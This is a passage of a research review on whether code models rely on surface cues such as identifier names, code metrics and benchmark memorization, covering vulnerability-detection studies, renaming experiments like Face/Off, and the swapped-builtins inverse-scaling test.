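Training with written reasoning cut false alarms on patched code from 95% to 56% for the models trained on V2N. But those models also found far fewer of the vulnerable functions, so the difference between their detection and false alarm rates rose only from 2.7 to 4.5 points. For models trained on V2P, this difference fell from 9.5 to 5.5 points. Reasoning mostly made the models label less code as vulnerable and did little to help them tell the two versions apart. The drop in detection was largest for deepseek-llm-7b-chat, which found 73% of the vulnerable functions in V2P without reasoning and 46% with it.

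The training explanations may be part of the problem. Whenever a label was wrong, GPT-5.4 had to explain a flaw that did not exist, and the smaller model then learned from that explanation.

The evidence for reasoning is stronger when the test code is rewritten without changing what it does. Huang and colleagues made seven such changes to the test functions, including random parameter names, extra line breaks and code that never runs. Without reasoning, F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 percentage points, much more than the small losses with reasoning reported in the previous section. The reasoning models' stability is better evidence on V2N, where they still separated the classes by 33 points, than on V2P, where a model already close to guessing has little performance to lose. The published losses pool all seven changes, which could hide a severe effect of one of them.

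### The size of the patch

Some patches change one condition, while others rewrite much of a function. If a model relies on surface differences, it should do better on pairs that differ more in their text. To test this, Huang and colleagues measured the similarity of each pair with CodeBLEU, a score based on shared words, syntax and data flow. They retrained the models on a version of V2P in which every vulnerable function had its patch in the same split.

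Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 50% on the most similar pairs (CodeBLEU above 0.95) and 63% on pairs scoring between 0.75 and 0.80. The other four models showed the same trend. But the rank correlations between similarity and detection were only −0.03 to −0.07, which were statistically significant because there were over 3,000 test functions. Even at the largest correlation, similarity accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks.

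This weak correlation does not necessarily come from a shortcut. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a pair differing by a single condition is harder to tell apart, even for a human expert. A better test would compare patches that repair the same flaw in the same way but differ in how much unrelated text they change.

The correlation was no longer detectable in the models trained with reasoning. Huang and colleagues warn that this could be a floor effect, with performance already too low for a harder pair to reduce it much. The accuracy figures support this warning, since Qwen2.5-Coder with reasoning scored between 52% and 56% in every similarity group, and guessing would score 50%.

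### Errors in the written reasoning

Huang and colleagues used another language model, Qwen3.5-plus, to compare the explanations behind wrong answers with the ones GPT-5.4 had written. It sorted the errors into eight categories:

| Category | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Control flow | Misjudging which lines can run, or in what order |
| Library behaviour | Wrong beliefs about what a standard function does |
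| Missing context | Ignoring checks made elsewhere in the program |
| Types and arithmetic | Confusing signed and unsigned numbers, or missing an overflow |
| Vulnerability definitions | Treating an ordinary bug as a security flaw, or naming the wrong type |
| Concurrency and object lifetimes | Missing a use of memory after the program has freed it |
| Trust in inputs | Treating checked data as dangerous, or unchecked data as safe |
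| Invented code | Describing variables or calls that are not there |

Control flow and library behaviour were much more common in false alarms than in missed flaws. When Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on V2N and tested on V2P, they made up 32.0% and 17.7% of its false alarms, but 6.1% and 5.2% of its misses. Misses more often involved definitions or concurrency. For deepseek-coder, trained and tested on V2N, those two categories made up 37.0% and 24.6% of the misses.

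A detector that misreads control flow will have trouble with patches, since many of them add an early return or a condition. However, the categories describe a model's written explanations, which may have had little to do with its verdict. They also depend on a single language model, which compared each explanation with a reference that could be wrong.

### Twenty-three counts

A detector could flag both versions of a function because it relies on properties that patches barely change. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, trained a conventional classifier on 23 code metrics, which are simple measurements of a function such as its number of loops, parameters and local variables. On PrimeVul, the classifier's F1 was 20.3%, compared with 20.7% for UniXcoder, the best of five fine-tuned code models, and 4.4% for random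 guessing. With only the number of local variables, the classifier still reached over 90% of the F1 it had with all 23 metrics.

Counts of variables, loops and parameters are a reasonable clue to where flaws might be, because large functions with many variables leave more room for mistakes. But these counts are nearly useless for telling whether someone has fixed a flaw. For example, the patch to `validGlxScreen` adds a condition but no variable, loop or parameter.

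Equal scores do not show that the code models rely on counts. Their predictions correlated with the metrics, mostly positively, though the models were less likely to label a function "vulnerable" if it had more parameters. A model that relied on a count would normally show such a correlation, but so would a model that relied on something that varies with the count, such as the number of memory operations, which tends to be higher in longer functions.

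Weissberg and colleagues therefore looked at what happened when the code changed. They took earlier and later versions of each function from its project's history, then used a linear formula to predict the change in a model's output from the changes in the 23 metrics:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the formula) / (total squared variation in the output changes)

R² is 1 if the metrics account for all the variation and 0 if they account for none. It was 0.42 for UniXcoder, 0.38 for PDBERT and 0.25 for LineVul, but close to zero for CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, which have about 7 billion parameters each.

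Weissberg and colleagues call this a causal dependence, which is too strong, because a real commit changes words, behaviour and counts together, and any of these could have changed the prediction. Adding an unused local variable would be a cleaner test, because it raises the count without affecting what the function does. There is no evidence of this dependence for the two larger models. Weissberg and colleagues suspect that those models use other simple features, because the models scored no higher, but a low score cannot show which features a model uses.

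The study offers another explanation for the previous section's finding that rewriting loops and conditions hardly affected UniXcoder. Exchanging `for` and `while` leaves the number of local variables unchanged, so it would also hardly affect a model that mostly counted variables.

### Which lines affect the answer

If a detector's answer depends on the flaw, the flawed line should matter more than the rest of the function. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, measured this with a score called detection alignment. An explanation method gives each line a relevance between 0 and 1, and the score compares these values with the truth, which is 1 for a vulnerable line and 0 for any other:

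alignment = sum of min(relevance, truth) / sum of max(relevance, truth)

Both sums run over all the lines of the function. CodeBERT, LineVul and a small version of CodeT5, all trained on Big-Vul, had average alignments of only about 0.08 to 0.12, although CodeT5's F1 on the same test was 0.93. Two more reliable explanation methods gave similar values, so the result did not depend on first-layer attention, the doubtful measure in *Broken Promises*.

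Still, alignment can be as low as 0.1 even when the vulnerable line has by far the highest relevance. If that line has relevance 1 and 30 other lines each have relevance 0.3, the alignment is 1 / (1 + 30 × 0.3) = 0.1. Alignment may also be low because the models received only the first 510 tokens of each function, which cut off about 40% of the vulnerable functions, in some cases perhaps before the flaw. And Big-Vul's labels are often wrong, so some of the lines labeled vulnerable may be harmless.

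In one example, a function copies a string with `strcpy` without checking its length. CodeBERT, this time trained on the Devign dataset, correctly flagged the function, but other lines, including one with `memcpy`, got higher relevance scores than the `strcpy` line. Pintore and colleagues point out that `memcpy` occurs in 766 of Devign's vulnerable functions and `strcpy` in only 36. The model could plausibly be using `memcpy` as a shortcut, but they do not give the counts for safe functions, where `memcpy` may be just as common. Deleting the `memcpy` line and running the model again would directly test whether that line affects the prediction.

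### Training on edited pairs

One remedy is to train the detector on pairs that differ only in the flaw. *VISION* does this for improper input validation, the type of flaw in `validGlxScreen`. Egea, Halder and Dutta used GPT-4o-mini to reverse each function's label with a small edit that added or removed a flaw. They trained a graph network on different mixtures of originals and edits. The network got both members of a pair right 4.5% of the time when trained only on originals, and 95.8% of the time when trained on equal shares of originals and edits.

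This improvement could also have come from the network learning to recognize GPT-4o-mini's style of editing. In 13,349 of the full dataset's 13,778 pairs, the original function is safe and GPT-4o-mini added the flaw. A rule that called every edited function vulnerable and every original safe would therefore get 96.9% of the pairs right without detecting any flaws. The two edited functions printed in the paper also have comments that identify the new vulnerability, although a graph of the code may leave comments out.

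The researchers reduced this risk by repeating the rarer kinds of example (original vulnerable functions and edited safe ones) until the training data was balanced. But the full dataset has only 429 of each, few enough for a network to memorize, and the test pairs presumably have the same imbalance as the rest. Scores for the rare kinds alone, or a test on patches that people wrote, would show whether the network depends on signs of editing.

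### Finding real flaws in 2026

All these detectors classify one function at a time, and most are small. Huang and colleagues doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem, but tested none above 8 billion parameters. The strongest models of 2026 work differently, as agents that can search a whole codebase, run programs and try out attacks.

Anthropic announced one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

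Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting them. On an index built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Its advantage in finding flaws is harder to measure, because no public benchmark for finding them in source code was still hard enough to distinguish the best models. At 21 organizations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 262% above the 2025 level in May, but the companies involved were also spending far more on finding them.

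Users' reports on the model vary. Mozilla judged it as good as elite security researchers. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked library, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Even so, curl's maintainers and Cloudflare both noted that it raised few false alarms. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at writing exploits, which lets it check whether a suspected flaw is real.

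Testing suspected flaws by trying to exploit them makes it hard to infer what the model's first suspicions depend on. An agent could pick out a function because it contains `memcpy`, try to attack it, and drop the suspicion when the attack fails. Its final report would contain few false alarms even if the initial choice relied on a shortcut. A working exploit proves that a flaw exists, but it doesn't show what led the model to it or whether the model overlooked others.

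CyberGym, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, does use patched code. The model receives a description of a known vulnerability and must produce a crash that does not also occur in the patched program, so words that both versions share are not enough. Mythos Preview came close to the highest achievable score. But the description already reveals that there is a flaw, and the model can run the program, whereas TrapEval's classifiers had only the text of a single function.

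TrapEval's results therefore do not predict how well Mythos Preview would do on V2P, and the model's record with real flaws does not show that it could tell the pairs apart by reading. To find out, researchers could give it single functions from pairs with carefully checked labels, first without the ability to run code and then with it. If it flagged both versions in the first test but only the vulnerable one in the second, its accuracy would depend on running the code.

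## Replacing names with placeholders and with misleading words

A model's score can fall when placeholders such as `var0` remove the cues in names or when misleading names add false cues. A model that does badly with placeholders may have needed information that only the names contained. If it does well with placeholders but badly with misleading names, it could answer from the rest of the code but relied on the false names instead.

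### Training code2vec without variable names

code2vec, the network that suggests method names, depends heavily on the names of variables, as its makers acknowledged from the start. Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018), in *code2vec*, explain that the network first turns a Java method into a syntax tree and collects triples from it, each made of two leaves and the path between them. For `x = 7`, the triple is `x`, the path up to the assignment and down again, and `7`. The network learns a vector for each part, gives every triple a weight, and predicts the method's name from the weighted average.

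Alon and colleagues hid parts of each triple from the trained network to measure what each part contributed. The network's F1 was 58.4 with complete triples, 40.6 with only the leaves and 12.3 with only the paths. The words therefore mattered much more than the structure, although the leaves also include values such as 7. The methods in the training data came from popular projects, where names are usually good, and the researchers report that predictions get worse when names are uninformative or misleading. They suggested training on a mixture of visible and hidden names.

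It takes very little to mislead the network. Compton, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Embedding Java Classes with code2vec*, changed `n` to `total` in a method that computes factorials, and code2vec suggested a completely different name with more confidence than before. Misspelling a variable called `done` in another method had the same effect. They then trained code2vec on 13.7 million methods in which random letters replaced every variable name, and trained a control network on equally many ordinary methods. These are the F1 scores for suggesting method names:

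| Variable names in training | Tested with ordinary names | Tested with random letters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.431 | 0.343 |
| Random letters | 0.384 | 0.386 |

The control network's score fell by 0.088 without the names. The network trained without names scored 0.043 higher than the control network on the same test, so about half of the loss came from evidence that was still in the code but the control network had not learned to use. The other half probably came from missing information, since nobody can tell that a method should be called `getName` if it only returns a field called `MVKHEQTR`.

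Compton and colleagues also used the networks' vectors as input for seven other tasks, scored so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect classifier gets 1. Hiding names in training raised the score for telling kinds of algorithm apart from 0.699 to 0.758, but lowered the score for identifying a program's author from 0.261 to 0.200. Programmers have their own naming habits, so names help identify the author.

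The highest score, 0.991, was for telling image-processing code from web code, up from 0.952. This is weak evidence that the network had learned what programs do, because library method names were still visible and it may have switched to relying on those.

### How Face/Off renames a program

Face/Off, a renaming framework that Shen and colleagues published in September 2026, applies the same idea to larger models. It consistently renames only the functions, parameters and variables that the supplied code defines. It leaves names from outside the snippet, such as Python's built-in functions, unchanged because renaming them could make the code refer to something else. Swapping the meanings of two built-in functions therefore requires a different experiment. After the renaming, a program checks that the syntax trees before and after are identical apart from the renamed tokens.

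Each program gets four sets of names. The last column gives invented examples for the summing loop:

| Condition | Where the names come from | Names for the summing loop |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The programmer | `sum_prices`, `prices`, `total`, `price` |
| Similar | Related words, found with the network CodeBERT | `add_costs`, `costs`, `amount`, `cost` |
| Anonymous | Numbered placeholders | `func0`, `para0`, `var0`, `var1` |
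| Misleading | Another program, chosen at random | `find_largest`, `scores`, `largest`, `score` |

In the misleading condition, Face/Off replaces a program's names with those from another program, matching them by kind and order of appearance, so a function's name replaces a function's name. It does not require the other program to do something very different, so some of the "misleading" names may by chance be fairly accurate.

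The models then do four tasks:

- In matching, the model says whether a description fits a function. The 600 functions come from CodeSearchNet, a collection of open-source code with its documentation.
- In search, it ranks functions by how well they fit a query.
- In summarization, it describes a function in one sentence, and the score measures how far the wording overlaps with the documentation.
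- In completion, it sees the beginning of a function from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and writes the rest. Tests check whether the finished function works. The model does not get the problem's description.

### Results for the four sets of names

These are the percentages of correct answers in matching and completion for three of the models:

| Model | Task | Original | Similar | Anonymous | Misleading |
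|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Matching | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Matching | 90.5 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | Matching | 94.0 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Completion | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Completion | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | Completion | 62.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 40.9 |

Misleading names gave the lowest score in every row, and also for GPT-3.5-turbo, the fourth model.

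The matching scores overstate how well models match descriptions to code, because half of the descriptions belonged to unrelated functions and were easy to reject. A model that always answered "no" would score 50%. GPT-4o-mini accepted 77% of the correct descriptions with the original names, 59% with anonymous names and 39% with misleading ones, so it erred mostly by rejecting correct descriptions.

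Search scores fell even more. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right function, so the right function counts 1 in first place and one half in second. For text-embedding-3, an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors, the score fell from 0.91 with the original names to 0.72 with anonymous names and 0.47 with misleading ones. With misleading names, GraphCodeBERT, which also receives data-flow information, scored somewhat higher than CodeBERT, which does not (0.46 against 0.37), but both had scored above 0.9 with the original names.

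Completion is an exception to the general pattern, because DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with anonymous names than with the originals. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and Shen and colleagues used only the longer ones, so the rise amounts to about five problems at most and could be chance. The fall to 57.5% with misleading names is much too large to be chance. All three models in the table also did better with placeholders than with similar words. The researchers hypothesize that placeholders are neutral, while a near-synonym can bring in associations that don't quite fit.

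One of their examples is a function that computes the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of some numbers from their mean. With misleading names, it began like this:

```python
def even_odd_count(num: list[float]) -> float:
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
```

GPT-3.5-turbo completed the function with code that counts the even and odd numbers and returns the difference. The printed input also contains an example call in which the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 1.0, but the generated code returns 0 for them. With the original or anonymous names, the model completed the function correctly.

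Completion is a doubtful test of whether a model's predictions rest on what the code does, even though this failure looks serious. The model is given only part of the program, so the function's name is good evidence of what the missing part should do. A programmer asked to finish `even_odd_count` might also decide that the first line was a mistake. The high scores with anonymous names suggest that the visible lines were usually enough to complete the function, unless the models had memorized HumanEval's solutions. Shen and colleagues say their results may include such effects.

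They also tried moving names from outside the snippet away from where the code uses them. An added line gives the outside function a new local name, which the code then uses. Since extra lines could themselves lower accuracy, a control version contained similar lines that did nothing. These lines alone cut GPT-3.5-turbo's matching accuracy on the original code from 78.3% to 64.0%. They made almost no difference for GPT-4o-mini, but moving the outside names lowered its accuracy by about 4 points beyond the drop from anonymous names and extra lines.

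### Following a false cue

Shen and colleagues tested whether misleading names led the models toward a particular wrong answer or only made them less accurate. They gave each model a function with two descriptions, the correct one and one belonging to the program that had supplied the misleading names. A model that relies on those names should choose the other program's description.

| Model | Original | Anonymous | Misleading |
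|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy did not fall when placeholders replaced the names, so it could choose the correct description from the rest of the code. When the names came from the other program, it chose that program's description for 24% of the functions, up from 1%. Loss of information cannot explain this increase, because the placeholder versions had no useful names either. This is the paper's best evidence that models use names as a shortcut, although three of the four models still chose correctly about 75% of the time.

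GPT-3.5-turbo probably scored 52.4% because it followed the names for about half of the functions and the code for the rest. Guessing would give a similar score, but the model reached 81.4% with placeholders, so it probably wasn't guessing.

With anonymous names, GPT-4o-mini accepted only 59% of correct descriptions when judging them alone, but it chose the correct description over a wrong one 99% of the time. Much of the earlier drop in matching scores must therefore have come from the model rejecting correct descriptions when no familiar word confirmed them, rather than from an inability to tell what the function did. The comparison was easy, though, since the wrong description usually concerned something unrelated.

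Misleading names also affected the models' summaries of functions. The summaries overlapped more with the description of the program the names came from than with a random description, but they still overlapped most with the correct description.

The function's name seems to matter most. When Shen and colleagues replaced one name at a time, the average overlap score for summaries was 16.8 after replacing a function name, 18.5 after a parameter and 19.0 after a local variable. Function names occurred only about once per snippet, and parameters more than three times. Repetition strengthened a cue in Hermann and colleagues' experiments with artificial data, but in Shen and colleagues' test the least repeated kind of name had the largest effect. A name that describes the whole function is closer in content to a summary than the name of a parameter or local variable is.

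### When the answer is in plain view

Names should matter less when the code settles the question nearby. Suppose the task is to give the type of a variable, and the code contains this line:

```python
count = []
```

The square brackets make `count` a list, even though the name suggests a number.

Shen and colleagues ran a control experiment on 317 variables, from 217 Python projects, whose types can be inferred from nearby values and operations. They removed comments and annotations that revealed the type, then replaced only that variable's name with either a placeholder or a real name that usually goes with a different type. The model had to choose the variable's type from 15 options.

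| Name of the variable | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Anonymous | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Misleading | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

Renaming changed scores by −3.2 to +2.2 percentage points relative to the original names, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The only significant difference was between the two renamed conditions for GPT-4o-mini. The model scored higher with misleading names than with placeholders, the opposite of what we would expect if misleading names lowered its score.

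GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini were also tested in the experiment with two descriptions, where false names misled them, so a model can follow names in one task and mostly ignore them in another. The researchers conclude that their main finding is limited because names have less influence when local evidence is enough.

The control does not quite establish that explanation, because it also differs from the main tasks in how many names it replaces. Face/Off normally replaces all the eligible names in a function with names from a single other program, so the false names are consistent with each other. The control replaces only one name and leaves the others to support the correct answer. Many of the variables also had simple types that the models nearly always got right. Renaming everything around the same 317 variables would show whether the models stay accurate because of the nearby evidence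 or because one false name is too weak a cue.

### Do the tasks reward names fairly?

One objection is that a good summary should use the names. Programmers write documentation in the same vocabulary as their code, so a model given `sum_prices` will probably write "price" and "total", as the documentation does. A model given `func0` might write "adds up the items in a list", which is correct but shares few words with "returns the total price".

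One of Shen and colleagues' own experiments supports the objection. They put all the tokens of each program in random order and asked GPT-3.5-turbo for a summary. The summaries' average overlap score was 15.0, the same as for intact programs with anonymous names, and summaries of the original programs scored only 18.8. A scrambled program does nothing, so a score that is the same for scrambled and working programs must depend mostly on words about the topic.

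The researchers accept that these tasks reward the use of names. They claim only that the models give names too much weight when names and code disagree. Their evidence comes from having the models choose between two descriptions, where the models made a particular mistake that could be predicted from the false names. They also say the type experiment limits this claim. A narrower concern is that Face/Off alters documentation that contains the renamed function's exact name, but this happened in only 2 of the 600 descriptions.

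The reply works for matching and for the choice between descriptions, but it is much weaker for the summarization scores. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 17.8 to 14.4 with anonymous names and to 13.7 with misleading ones, but these scores don't measure how many summaries were wrong.

### Warning the model, or retraining it

Better instructions should help if models follow misleading names only because nobody has warned them. Shen and colleagues tried two methods: adding examples with altered names and correct answers to the prompt, and telling the model that names might be altered and that it should replace them with placeholders before answering. Either method could recover part of the performance lost to misleading names, with little effect on ordinary code, but even together they never recovered all of it.

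For smaller models, they changed the training data instead. They fine-tuned each network on original names, on anonymous names, or on equal shares of both, which is the mixture that Alon and colleagues had suggested eight years earlier. The table gives overlap scores for summaries:

| Network | Names in training | Original | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | Original | 22.6 | 16.8 | 11.7 |
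| CodeT5 | Anonymous | 20.9 | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| CodeT5 | Half and half | 22.7 | 19.3 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Original | 22.2 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Anonymous | 20.7 | 17.9 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Half and half | 21.3 | 17.8 | 13.2 |

Training only on code with placeholder names helped most against misleading names, but it lowered scores on ordinary code by 1.0 to 1.8 points for these two networks and CodeBERT. Training on the mixture lowered them less, and not at all for CodeT5. The mixture helped just as much when placeholders replaced the names, but only a little when the names were misleading. This makes sense because every name in the mixture is either accurate or a placeholder, so a network can learn from it to predict without names but gets no examples of misleading ones.

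In an earlier experiment, reported in *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also changed the names in the training data, fine-tuning GraphCodeBERT separately on each renamed version. In Java code search, its score fell from 70.4% to 17.4% when random strings replaced all names, and to 17.0% when real names were shuffled between programs. Wang and colleagues take the slightly lower scores for shuffled names as a sign that such names mislead the network. But the difference is tiny, probably because fine-tuning on shuffled names did not teach the network to rely on them.

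The drop in performance also depended on the task. Replacing names with random strings lowered GraphCodeBERT's F1 only from 94.9% to 86.8% when the task was to judge whether two pieces of Java code do the same thing. Programs can be compared without any English words, but code search requires matching code to a query written in English.

### Names as keys to memorized answers

The models in *Face/Off* were old when the paper appeared. The newest dated from 2024, and CodeBERT from 2020. *When Names Disappear* (Le et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, some of which are newer.

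One study renamed programs in four ways: with placeholders, with strings of look-alike characters, with terms from another field (such as `adrenaline_fd`), and with misleading names (such as `compute_max` for a function that adds). The study released its renamed version of ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes, as ClassEval-Obf.

GPT-4o recognized one of the ClassEval programs as a Minesweeper game from names such as `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`. After renaming, it described the code line by line as updates to a grid and never mentioned a game. Over the whole benchmark, renaming lowered GPT-4o's score for summarizing classes from 87.3 to 58.7 and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o was also the grader and compared all the summaries with reference texts, so the objection about vocabulary applies here too.

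On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, renaming hardly affected summaries. GPT-4o's score fell from 73.4 to 70.1, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose slightly. Le and colleagues attribute this to the original names, which were mostly too short to carry much meaning. The median variable name is about two characters long in LiveCodeBench, compared with about eight in ClassEval.

It is surprising, then, that renaming did so much harm when the models had to predict the output of the contest programs. The researchers used the 96 most complicated solutions and averaged five attempts at each:

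| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Another field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |

Misleading names did the most damage in Face/Off, but here they did less damage than look-alike strings to every model, and almost none to GPT-4o. The models were evidently not predicting the output that a false name suggested. The look-alikes may have been hardest because a model that steps through a program has to keep its variables apart, which is difficult when their names are nearly identical. A person would have the same trouble, and it would not depend on what the names mean.

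Another explanation from Le and colleagues is that familiar names help a model recall a benchmark program whose output it has already seen. They tested this by giving the programs new inputs with different correct outputs and counting how often a model answered with the old output. They left out programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a model could give the old output by chance. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old output for 13 programs with the original names, 5 with look-alikes and 2 with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the numbers were 9, 5 and 3.

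This is good evidence that these two models had memorized some answers and that the names helped to retrieve them. Scores on well-known benchmarks can therefore be too high, and the researchers recommend testing with new inputs as well as new names. But memorization cannot account for all the losses. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on LiveCodeBench, yet look-alike names lowered its score by 7.5 points.

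The ClassEval output test had only 37 programs, so each one counts for 2.7 percentage points. GPT-4o's drop from 76.6% to 70.2% when placeholders replaced the names amounts to two or three programs.

### Three models from 2025

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested newer models on CRUXEval, a benchmark of small Python functions whose output the model has to predict. The study replaced all names with random ones from 50 popular Python projects. These are real words that don't fit the code, but unlike Face/Off's misleading names, they don't all suggest the same wrong purpose. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98.4%, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-5 Nano's fell from 97.2% to 93.9%, and GPT-5.2's from 99.2% to 75.8%.

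GPT-5.2's result may not reflect extreme reliance on names, because other changes had nearly the same effect. Its accuracy was 76.4% after rewriting that included exchanging loop types, and 79.6% when only the inputs changed. With the original programs and inputs, it was 76.2% when the prompt also included an instruction to consider types and errors. This instruction caused some of the mistakes by leading GPT-5.2 to predict errors that would not occur, but Spiess and colleagues could not explain most of the mistakes.

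Almost any change brought GPT-5.2 down from 99% to between 76% and 80%, so the 99% is the unusual figure. The model may have memorized the benchmark and recalled the answers only when everything had its usual wording. Le and colleagues counted how often a model gives the old output for a new input, and the same count for GPT-5.2 would test this. Until someone does that, the drop after renaming is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 was following the names.

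*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026), a small case study, provides similar evidence for another recent model. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected the misleading names in every test on readable JavaScript but kept them when it restored deliberately scrambled code, often beside comments that described the operation correctly. People also make confident mistakes when names mislead them, and *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tests whether reasoning models share this weakness.

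## Exchanging the meanings of two Python functions

Renaming changes a program's words and keeps its behaviour. An experimenter can also keep the familiar words and change what they refer to. Python allows this even for its built-in functions, such as `len`, which returns the length of something, and `print`, which displays it. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, gave language models prompts like this one to complete:

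```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

The first line exchanges the two names, so `len` now displays its argument and `print` returns its argument's length. The text in quotation marks is a docstring, a description for human readers. A programmer would normally finish this function with `print(len(x))`, but after the exchange the correct line is `len(print(x))`.

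When `print_len("cat")` is called in the correct version, `print("cat")` returns the length, 3, and `len(3)` displays it. In the usual version, `len("cat")` displays the word "cat" and returns Python's empty value, `None`. The program then stops with an error because `print` can't measure the length of `None`.

Unlike replacing names with placeholders, exchanging the meanings of two functions removes no information, because the first line contains everything needed for the right answer. It also changes the program's meaning, since the one added line makes the usual continuation wrong.

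### A thousand functions from GitHub

In December 2022, Miceli-Barone and colleagues downloaded 559 Python projects with at least 100 stars each from GitHub. They randomly picked 1,000 functions that had a docstring and used at least two built-in functions, and turned each into a test:

1. Choose two of the built-in functions at random.
2. Write a line that exchanges their names, followed by the function's first line and docstring. This is the prompt.
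3. Keep the original body as the wrong continuation.
4. Exchange the two names throughout the body to get the correct continuation.

Correct code can look strange after the exchange. For example, when `len` and `open` exchange meanings, a function that reads the first few bytes of a file has to open it with `len(path, 'rb')`.

The models did not have to write anything. A language model gives a probability for each possible next token, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole continuation. The experimenters compared the two bodies:

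share = P(correct body) / (P(correct body) + P(wrong body))

loss = −ln(share)

A model passes a test if the share is above 0.5. If it assigns both bodies the same probability, the loss is 0.69, and higher losses are worse.

This scoring gives no credit to a model that solves the problem in a third way, for instance by exchanging the names back inside the function.

### Larger models and larger losses

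Every model always gave the wrong body the higher probability, so accuracy was zero for all of them. Some model families still showed inverse scaling, where performance gets worse as models get larger, because the loss could rise even though accuracy could not fall. For example, if a small model gives the correct body a 0.02 share of the probability and a large one gives it 0.001, both are wrong, but the loss is 3.9 for the small model and 6.9 for the large one.

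The last column below is the correlation between the logarithms of model size and loss. A positive value means that larger models did worse.

| Family | Sizes tested, in billions of parameters | Training | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 6, from 0.125 to 13 | Mostly English text | 0.94 |
| GPT-3 | 4, from 0.35 to 175 | Text from the web | 0.97 |
| InstructGPT | 4, from 0.35 to 175 | GPT-3, then examples written or checked by people | 0.94 |
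| CodeGen-multi | 4, from 0.35 to 16 | English, then several programming languages | 0.46 |
| CodeGen-mono | 4, from 0.35 to 16 | CodeGen-multi, then more Python | 0.10 |
| Codex | 2, 12 and 175 | Code | −1.00 |
| FLAN-T5 | 5, from 0.08 to 11 | Text and many language tasks | 0.01 |

Inverse scaling was clear only in the three families trained mainly on ordinary text. The correlation of −1.00 for Codex means very little, because it comes from two models and any two points lie on a straight line. The other correlations are also uncertain, because each comes from only four to six models.

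The CodeGen-mono models are CodeGen-multi models with extra training on Python. They had higher losses than the models they came from, perhaps because the extra training strengthened the usual associations of words like `len`.

Another version of the test, run on the first GPT-3 models, used functions from the projects themselves or from outside libraries. The models still gave the wrong body the higher probability, and larger models still did worse, but the losses were smaller. This fits the idea that the models were following familiar usage, since those functions are less standardized than `len` and `print`.

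### What the chat models did

OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models did not report probabilities, so Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed each model both complete programs and asked which was more likely to be correct, requiring it to reply with only a number. Each pair appeared once in each order, so a model that always chose the first program would score 50%.

GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 scored below 4%. Claude-instant 1.1 and Claude 1.3 scored between 10% and 18%, and the presumably larger Claude 1.3 did better. Scores this far below 50% mean the models could tell the programs apart and systematically chose the wrong one.

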